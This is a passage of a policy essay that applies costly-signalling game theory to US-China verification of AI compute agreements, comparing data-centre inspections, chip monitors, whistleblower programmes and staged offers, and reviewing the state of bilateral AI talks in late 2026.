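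Experts disagree about how well interviews and whistleblower programmes would work. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective because they have a strong record elsewhere. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Harack and colleagues think they are less suited to verifying an agreement by themselves, but could be politically useful alone or alongside other checks. The cautious view seems better for judging a state's intentions, because the state most likely to cheat may also be the one whose employees have the most to fear from talking.

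Real protection for whistleblowers would be a large concession for a government that punishes contact with foreigners. But that would be true of a peaceful authoritarian government too, so refusal would show little about intent. Staff also know much more than inspectors need to hear, which is why Baker and colleagues want whistleblower programmes to be narrow in scope and out of public view.

### What each measure takes from an honest state and from a cheat

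The first-step game gives a way to compare these measures. When trust was one third and the first-step stakes were 0.4, accepting inspection separated security seekers from expansionists if it reduced a security seeker's payoff by less than 0.53 and an expansionist's by more than 0.27. The table scores each measure on the same scale, on which a state loses 1 if it is exploited in the later round. An honest state loses through exposure and inconvenience. A cheating state loses the same amount, plus what it would have gained from the cheating that inspection prevents.

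| Measure | Honest state loses | Cheating state loses | Who would accept | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of chips, unchecked | 0.05 | 0.05 | Both | Ready |
| List of chips, with counting and cameras | 0.15 | 0.25 | Both | Ready |
| Visits that check hardware and limit connections | 0.25 | 0.5 | Only the honest state | Nearly ready |
| Visits with access to code and models | 0.7 | 1.0 | Neither | Ready |
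| Network devices and a joint data centre | 0.1 | 0.7 | Only the honest state | Design stage |
| New mechanisms in chips that the rival's companies make | 0.6 | 1.1 | Neither | Years away |
| Interviews and protected whistleblowers | 0.2 | 0.3 | Only the honest state | Ready, but of uncertain effect |

The scores are guesses, and the order of the rows is easier to defend than the numbers. The score for interviews is the least certain. If staff were half as likely to reveal cheating as in the table, the cheating state would lose only 0.25, and it would accept interviews too.

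Among the measures available soon, visits that check hardware and limit connections look like the best choice. They would prevent large secret training runs on the declared chips without inspectors needing to see any code.

Baker and colleagues recommend several independent checks, so that one can catch what another misses. This makes sense for catching cheats, but each check also exposes the host, so adding more isn't always better. If the losses added up, a state that accepted counting, hardware visits and interviews would lose 0.6, and an honest state would refuse. The real total would probably be lower, because one team could both count chips and check their connections, but the negotiators would have to work out the total before asking for all three.

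The right measure also depends on how much the rivals trust each other. Suppose trust is only 10 percent and the first-step stakes are 0.1. A security seeker will then accept a loss of at most 0.12, and an expansionist will refuse any loss above 0.1. The only measure in the table that meets both conditions is the network devices with a joint data centre, which nobody has built. If the first step has almost no other stakes, the limit for both types rises to nearly 0.2, and a checked list of chips would work too. So bitter rivals should probably start with that list, even though it would reveal nothing between states that trusted each other more.

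### Why a cheap check can still be informative

If network devices and a joint data centre expose almost nothing, accepting them may seem too easy to prove anything. A costly signal is supposed to impose a real loss on the sender, and an honest state would lose only 0.1 by accepting these devices.

As with the used-car seller's guarantee, the signal depends on the two types giving up different amounts. A state that never meant to train a forbidden model gives up little when a device makes secret training impossible, but a state that did mean to train one gives up its plan.

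Real governments vary, so some of each type will accept almost any measure. Suppose that trust starts at one third, and compare two offers:

| Offer | Security seekers that accept | Expansionists that accept | Trust after acceptance | Trust after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with access to code and models | 20% | 5% | 67% | 30% |
| Network devices and a joint data centre | 80% | 20% | 67% | 11% |

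Accepting either offer is equally convincing, because a security seeker is four times as likely as a hostile state to accept each one. But four in five peaceful governments refuse the first offer and remain under suspicion. Most of them accept the second and so give evidence of their intentions. Refusing the second offer is also much stronger evidence of hostility, because few peaceful governments have a reason to refuse it. A check that exposes less therefore makes it harder for a hostile state to pass off its refusal as an honest objection.

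All this depends on whether the inspection actually prevents cheating. In the table of losses, the cheating state's loss of 0.7 consists of 0.1 for exposure and 0.6 for the cheating it can no longer do. If the device would stop only some attempts, the 0.6 shrinks in proportion. An expansionist that expected it to stop one attempt in ten would lose only 0.16 and would accept inspection. An expansionist refuses only if it expects the device to stop at least 28 percent of attempts.

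How much a rival can learn from a host's acceptance of a device depends on how well the host thinks the device works, because the host chooses whether to accept it. A government that privately believes it can defeat a device will accept it readily, and a rival that thinks the device is sound will draw the wrong conclusion. Acceptance of an untested device should therefore raise trust very little. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for red teaming, in which experts try to break a system so that its makers can repair it. Both would improve the devices. If the two governments ran the tests together, they would also come closer to agreeing on how well a device works, which would make acceptance easier to interpret.

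Paying a share of the joint data centre would reveal little about a state's intent, since it would cost benign and hostile states the same. Joining the research would not prove much either, since a state can help design a monitor for years and then decline to install it.

### Who makes the device, and who checks it

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip it sold to Chinese customers. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had claimed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

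Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes Nvidia as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", which would give hackers a way in.

The regulator may have been using a security complaint as leverage in a trade dispute, since Washington had restricted H20 sales that April and only recently agreed to let them resume. But public documents gave grounds for the worry. Congress had been considering the Chip Security Act since May, and in July the White House had told officials in its AI plan to explore location checks on advanced chips. A Chinese government would have had reason to worry whether it was peaceful or planning to break an agreement, so the complaint was almost useless as evidence of China's intentions.

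Nvidia's later conduct would not have reassured Beijing much. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the company planned an optional update when it first demonstrated its location software in private. By the end of November 2026, it was making some foreign cloud companies install the software. Nvidia has published the code of the program that customers install, and says that it only reads data and changes nothing on the machine, so this is not a secret backdoor. But the episode showed that a chip supplier can tighten its terms under pressure from its own government.

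An inspector can't settle the question by examining the chip because, as Harack and colleagues explain, nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is good enough against a highly capable adversary. Destroying and examining a random sample would give some assurance about the other chips, but only if both sides knew what a clean chip should look like, and makers guard their designs closely.

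Fleet Intelligence shows how much can depend on one supplier. To prove that it is genuine and that nobody has altered its settings, a chip signs measurements with certificates that Nvidia issued. An Nvidia service then compares them with Nvidia's reference values and returns a pass or a fail. This is reasonable for a customer who already trusts Nvidia, but under a treaty China would have to let an American company judge its compliance. The United States would face the same problem with Huawei's chips, which matters because Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres were close to zero in 2026, according to The Standard.

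The host has to know that the device sends out only what the agreement allows, and the verifier has to know that the information sent is true. If either side builds the device alone, the other has good reason to refuse it.

One solution is to keep the device simple. A monitor on a network cable doesn't need the most advanced circuits, so the two states could make it together in an older factory, or test it without taking it apart. Harack and colleagues prefer devices outside the chip partly for this reason.

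Cankaya and colleagues go further and design a device that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. Each side relies only on certain components and can watch the output of the others. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, sits on the line that carries the commitments to the verifier and gives the host a copy of everything that leaves. The host can recalculate each commitment and confirm that nothing else was sent, but it can't interfere with the verifier's copy.

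States could also use the chips' own features and the network devices together, so that a cheater would have to defeat both. Harack and colleagues favour this because the two systems depend on different suppliers. However, it suits the verifier better than the host, whose secrets might leak through either system.

A monitoring device should not be able to switch chips off. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches. A host that accepts a monitor risks exposure, and a kill switch adds the risk of losing its computing in a crisis, when an honest state might need it most. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would reduce the danger but not remove it.

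A judge should therefore ask who would make the device before drawing conclusions from a refusal. Suppose trust, the probability that the state is a security seeker, is one third, and that 90 percent of security seekers and 95 percent of expansionists would refuse a monitor built by their rival. A refusal then lowers trust only to 32 percent. If the two states build the monitor together and the host can check everything it sends, perhaps 25 percent of security seekers and 80 percent of expansionists would refuse, so a refusal would lower trust to 14 percent.

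## Making an AI offer believable when power may shift quickly

Suppose that in 2027 the United States and China let each other's inspectors check the hardware in their AI data centres, and each becomes more confident that the other is peaceful. Three years later, one of them builds AI systems that design weapons and break into computer networks far better than anything its rival has. It accepted inspection when it had much less to gain from cheating, so its rival has to decide how strongly that acceptance still suggests peaceful intent.

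Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study the extreme case, in which AI may give the leading state a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every kind of contest indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that AI could do this, because the leader would also have to reduce any retaliation, including nuclear, to a bearable level. But a rival government might still believe that AI could, and attack before the leader was ready. Patell and Guest treat the United States as the possible leader and ask how it could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival.

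Any signal sent today faces two problems. The power shift problem is that a loss that seems large now may be trivial to a state that AI has made much richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change, either because new leaders take office or because the same leaders want more once dominance is within reach.

### Why a larger payment doesn't reveal intent

In their model, the leading state and its rival act in this order:

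1. The leader, which knows whether it is a security seeker or an expansionist, sends a signal of some size.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which hurts both sides.
3. If there is no war, the leader gains its decisive advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival.

Suppose each side loses 6 in a war. Dominating the rival is worth 20 to an expansionist and nothing to a security seeker, and the rival loses 20 if it is dominated.

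Suppose the rival will attack unless the leader tries to prove its good intentions with a sunk cost, such as paying for a neutral data centre. A security seeker will pay up to 6 to avoid the war. An expansionist will pay up to 26, because it avoids the same war and then gets to dominate the rival. Any payment large enough to deter the expansionist is therefore far more than the security seeker will pay. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader bears them whatever it does later.

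In Patell and Guest's model, the signal is a pure payment, and the expansionist gains more from being believed. Kydd's game is the opposite, because the first step itself makes an expansionist give up a chance to exploit its rival.

The result depends on strong assumptions: the leader is certain to gain the advantage, the rival knows this, war hurts both types equally, and the signal does nothing to slow the leader down. The last assumption matters most for inspection. Paying for a building doesn't interfere with a secret weapons project, but inspections that would uncover the project do. Patell and Guest also deliberately leave out agreements that would stop any state from gaining a decisive advantage, and a verified limit on training runs might be one. Their argument is therefore strong against expensive gestures but weaker against inspection that works.

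### Penalties, deposits and closed options

With the same numbers, a hands-tying penalty of at least 20, due only if the leader broke its word, would stop an expansionist from using its advantage. Both types would then accept the penalty, so accepting it would reveal nothing about the leader's type, but the rival would still be safe. The types separate only if the penalty is at least 26 and the expansionist also expects to lose at least 6 by leaving alone a rival that could catch up. Such an expansionist would rather fight now than promise restraint and have to keep the promise.

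No one seems likely to impose a penalty of 20. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it, and other governments would lose much of their leverage over a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment suggesting that the fear of a bad reputation can make assurances credible, but they doubt this fear would be enough when the prize is so large.

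A more concrete option is for the leader to deposit something valuable with a third party and lose it if it turned on its rival. Money works badly as a deposit because AI might make the leader too rich to miss it. Patell and Guest suggest putting AI chips in a country over which the leader has little control. The leader could still use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the leader broke its word. An aggressive leader might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to strike two places at once.

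This arrangement would also make those chips easier to inspect. But American policy was moving the other way in late 2026. On 20 November President Trump announced penalties for companies that try to build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The leader's most ambitious option is to make the attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Its AI systems might lack the dangerous abilities or reliably refuse to use them, or its weapons might fire only after an enemy had attacked. Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. Even a harmless system might help build a dangerous successor or invent a weapon that works without AI.

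The rival would need to verify that the systems it can see are safe and that no others exist. Ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing inside the United States. So foreclosure doesn't replace intrusive inspection, because without inspectors the rival would have no reason to believe in it.

### How doubt about the advantage helps

In the model, the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 30 percent, because it loses 6 from a war and 20 from domination. If the leader is certain to gain the advantage, the rival holds back only when it is at least 70 percent sure the leader won't dominate it.

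Now suppose the rival sees an 80 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60 percent chance that the leader will get there first. The leader then has a 48 percent chance of gaining the advantage, and a trust of 37.5 percent is enough to prevent an attack. Patell and Guest consider this case more realistic, and it is their main reason for thinking that reassurance might work. If the rival also expects to catch up later, the leader's promises need to hold for only a few years.

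Doubt about whether the leader will gain the advantage also makes changes of leadership less dangerous. Suppose the leader has proved that it is a security seeker, but there is a 40 percent chance that it will have become expansionist by the time it can act. The rival attacks if the advantage is certain. If the chance of the advantage is 48 percent, the rival's chance of being dominated falls from 40 percent to 19 percent, so it does not attack.

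But doubt doesn't make a payment any more revealing. An expansionist with a 48 percent chance of winning 20 would still pay up to 15.6 to avoid war, and a security seeker only 6. Doubt does change how much trust the rival needs.

Inspection could make war more likely by removing a rival's doubt about how far ahead the leading state is. Suppose inspections of American AI raise Beijing's trust in American intentions from 50 to 60 percent, but also show that American AI is further ahead than Beijing had thought, so that Beijing's estimate of the chance of a decisive American advantage rises from 48 to 80 percent. Its estimated chance of being dominated then rises from 24 to 32 percent, which is enough to start a war in this example. Patell and Guest see a similar danger in some of their own proposals, since a special rule for AI weapons might suggest that such weapons were coming. An offer from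 the leading state should therefore show what its chips are doing without revealing how capable its best models are.

### The same shift in Kydd's game

When trust is 20 percent, a first step separates security seekers from expansionists if its stakes, α, are between 0.40 and 0.67 of what comes later. Suppose the step is a set of data-centre visits with an α of 0.5. A security seeker accepts, but an expansionist refuses because it would give up 0.5 for a one-in-five chance of gaining 2 by exploiting a peaceful rival, which is worth only 0.4.

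Then AI progress makes the stakes in the later round five times as large. The visits are the same, but α falls to 0.1. An expansionist still gives up 0.5 by accepting them but now expects to gain 2, so it would also accept if that were enough to convince its rival.

| Growth in the later stakes | α for the same visits | Who accepts at 20% trust | How often security seekers then cooperate | Size of step needed to separate the types |
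|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Only security seekers | Always | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| Twofold | 0.25 | Security seekers and a quarter of expansionists | 63% of the time | 0.80 to 1.33 |
| Fivefold | 0.10 | Security seekers and a quarter of expansionists | 25% of the time | 2.00 to 3.33 |

Accepting the visits no longer separates the types once the later stakes grow by more than a quarter. In the last two rows, both governments know how much the stakes will grow, so a security seeker treats acceptance as encouraging but inconclusive.

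The outcome is worse if only one side sees the growth coming. A government whose own companies have told it about a breakthrough may know that α is 0.1 while its rival still believes it is 0.5. Every expansionist government in that position accepts the visits, and the rival takes each acceptance as proof of peaceful intent. The rival should still put the chance of peaceful intent at 20 percent, so four in five of the governments it then cooperates with will exploit it. If neither side foresaw the growth, the signal was honest when the government sent it, and the remaining worry is whether its aims have changed since.

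In the cases so far, the value of peace and the value of exploiting a rival have grown together. If only the prize for exploitation grows, from 2 to anything above 3.33, no first step of any size separates the types at 20 percent trust. A decisive advantage would probably resemble this case, because it raises the value of domination much more than the value of peace.

### Computing that nobody has declared

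All these calculations assume that a cheat gives up something by accepting inspection. An expansionist with a secret data centre gives up almost nothing, because it can open its declared ones to inspectors and do the forbidden work in the secret one.

In the earlier example, 80 percent of security seekers and 20 percent of expansionists would accept the offer of network devices and a joint data centre, and acceptance raised trust from one third to 67 percent. If half of all expansionists have a hidden site big enough for their plans, and all of those accept while the rest still accept at the 20 percent rate, then 60 percent of expansionists accept and trust after acceptance is only 40 percent. If one expansionist in ten has such a site, trust reaches 59 percent.

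An honest state can't prove that it has no secret data centre, but it can make one harder to hide. It could open its records of chip purchases, admit inspectors to undeclared sites at short notice and protect staff who report violations. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million of the world's leading chips and couldn't trace about 3.4 million of them to either an owner or China. Most of these are probably in ordinary commercial use, but a rival with no better information can't rule out that some are in a secret data centre.

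A country's list of its data centres could also miss rented computing. Chinese companies can use advanced chips in other countries' data centres without owning them. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this on 16 November 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A Chinese list that covered only sites in China could be accurate and still leave out the computing that mattered. American companies' foreign data centres raise the same difficulty, so both countries' lists would have to cover chips by who uses them as well as by where they are.

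### Why the government has to bind its companies

Private companies run most of the computing that an American offer would have to cover. A president who opened only government data centres to inspection would offer very little, and Beijing would probably not accept that the companies were separate from the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as an extension of American state power. They also note that the Pentagon has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards of up to $200 million for military uses of AI.

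Before making the offer, the government needs the legal power to make companies declare their chips and admit inspectors. Otherwise it may have to retreat, as Washington did in 1987 when contractors and intelligence agencies objected to inspections it had already demanded. A law is also better evidence of intent than a presidential promise, because passing or repealing it takes a public fight. But Congress could take longer to pass one than the companies take to build their next generation of models. The government could start by buying only from companies that accept inspection, but that would miss any company that doesn't want its business.

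Some companies have made similar offers voluntarily. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to do so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Admitting evaluators would be a costly signal if they could see unreleased models and publish what they found, because a careless company would then have more to lose than a careful one. Until they can, a careless company could make the same pledge almost as easily as a careful one. Altman's pledge is the weaker evidence because he made it after a competitor had, when matching it was good publicity. Evaluators who answer to American companies wouldn't reassure Beijing much either. But a company that has learned to work with outside evaluators, and to keep them away from what they don't need to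 see, will have fewer grounds to object when a treaty requires inspections.

### Building an offer in stages

The first step should take something away from a government that plans to cheat. For rivals with moderate trust, this suggests visits that check hardware and limit connections, and for bitter rivals, a verified list of chips. Many diplomats would rather begin with something easy, such as a hotline or an exchange of experts, because a failed first step makes every later step harder. They are right that an early failure can damage relations, and easy steps can build the offices and habits that harder ones need. But a government that treats easy steps as evidence of its rival's intentions will overestimate the rival's good will.

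Each stage of cooperation needs its own new inspection, large enough for what is at stake in that stage. Splitting the later cooperation into instalments limits the damage from any one betrayal, but it doesn't keep an early signal convincing as the stakes grow. At 20 percent trust, even a very long series of instalments lowers the smallest convincing α only from 0.40 to about 0.20, while a fivefold growth in stakes reduces the α of the original visits to 0.10. AI may advance faster than negotiations, so each step could be too small by the time negotiators agree on it. They could settle several steps in advance and tie each to a level of AI capability instead of a date, but both sides would then have to reveal roughly how capable their models are.

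The order of concessions also matters, because a concession made in reply to a rival's is much weaker evidence of benign intent. The two governments could avoid this problem with the cryptographic commitments that the network devices use. Each would publish a commitment to its list of data centres, and once both commitments were public, each would publish the list itself. Neither could change its list after reading the other's. One side could still refuse to publish its list, but its refusal would be public.

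Strictly equal inspection terms may be the wrong goal, because the state leading in AI has more to prove to a rival that fears it and also more secrets to lose. In one possible exchange, the United States would allow more visits to its data centres, and China, whose chips outsiders know less about, would provide a fuller list of them.

A state planning to cheat would like to leave an agreement quietly, so the agreement should make leaving slow and obvious. If a forbidden training run takes four months and a state must give 30 days' notice before expelling inspectors, its rival has about five months to respond. If better chips cut the run to one month, the rival has only about two months, so the notice period should get longer as training gets faster.

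The consequences can also be automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a complaint from one participant started a countdown, after which United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest use this as a precedent for punishments that don't depend on anyone's courage at the time. A camera that stops working in a Chinese data centre could start a similar countdown. But cameras fail for innocent reasons, and a system that punishes a power cut might cause the crisis it was meant to prevent. Allowing governments to stop the countdown would solve that problem, but a powerful government that had cheated could then stop it too.

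An agreement also has to survive changes of leadership. A new government that simply lets existing inspections continue shows very little about its intentions, because ending them would cause a scandal and continuing them requires nothing. It would show more by taking a new step in its first months, such as opening another site to inspectors or accepting a longer notice period. The existing inspections should continue in the meantime, so that a slow transition doesn't look like a withdrawal.

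This suits the United States, which holds a presidential election every four years, better than China, whose president faces no term limit. Type can also shift when a leader stays in office and grows more ambitious. Renewing the agreement every few years, and whenever either side's AI reaches an agreed level, would cover both countries. But it would also give every new president an occasion to walk away that an agreement without renewal dates would not.

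### A possible sequence for the United States and China

The table combines these rules in a sequence that neither government has proposed. Each government starts with 10 percent trust in the other. The last column shows a government's trust in its rival after the rival completes each stage. It assumes that 80 percent of the remaining security seekers agree to continue each time, while the share of remaining expansionists who agree falls from 50 to 30 to 20 percent. The first stage barely changes trust because nearly every government would accept it.

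| Stage | What both governments do | What a cheat loses | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reports | Make their AI companies report serious incidents, and warn each other of those that cross a border | Almost nothing | 10% |
| 2. Lists | Declare all large AI data centres, including rented and foreign ones, and let the rival count chips at a few sites it chooses | The chance to move declared chips unseen | 15% |
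| 3. Visits | Pass laws that make companies admit inspectors, who check hardware and limit connections | Large secret training runs at declared sites | 32% |
| 4. Devices | Install jointly built network monitors, open a neutral data centre and limit the size of training runs | Most other secret computing at declared sites | 65% |

The percentages are guesses, but they illustrate how much the result depends on the speed of AI progress. If that progress raises the stakes so much that 70 percent of expansionists accept the third stage and 50 percent accept the fourth, trust ends at 25 percent instead of 65. The two governments would have completed the same inspections but still not trust each other enough to rely on them.

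Engineers would have to start work on the fourth stage during the first, because nobody has yet built the devices or the neutral data centre. Joint research wouldn't count as a signal, but it would shorten the gap between stages. The weakest point is probably the move from the second stage to the third, because both governments would have to overrule their own companies while trust is still only 15 percent, and each could reasonably say it was too early.

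### Where the talks stood in December 2026

By early December 2026 the two governments had not completed even the first stage. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they held their first AI dialogue shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington in September. At the summit they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry also expected the next round in November.

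The White House announcement of the channel gave no start date and didn't specify which incidents would justify a warning or what each side would have to share, according to a September report by the Greek technology site InfoCom. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that by mid-November public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

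On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. This was the closest the announced agenda came to verification, but it isn't very close, because a government can explain how it tests models without letting anyone watch.

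Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and there seems to have been no separate public session of the dialogue that month. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ reported that nobody had announced what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent also described an understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

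The promise is cheap talk, as is the similar one Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024 that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Neither government has publicly proposed letting the other's inspectors or devices into its data centres. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed any "globalist" regulation or anything else that might control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Taken literally, that would rule out inspectors, although a day later he promised joint guardrails with Xi. Beijing sounds more favourable to rules. At the White House in September, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi repeated the call in Shenzhen. But Beijing's complaint about Nvidia's chips showed that it distrusts American-made monitoring technology.

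These positions reveal little about either side's intentions. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said on a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to think it can catch up, VOA reported. A state that is behind gains from limits on the leader whether or not it is peaceful, just as Moscow would have gained from the ban on nuclear weapons it proposed in 1946. The leader has reason to resist limits even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

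The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia. If the incident channel opens, it may provide some evidence of benign intent. Most warnings will concern accidents that the other side has already noticed, and sending those proves nothing. Reporting an accident that the rival could not have found would be stronger evidence, because it would reveal something about a secret system, which a state with a hidden programme would most like to avoid.
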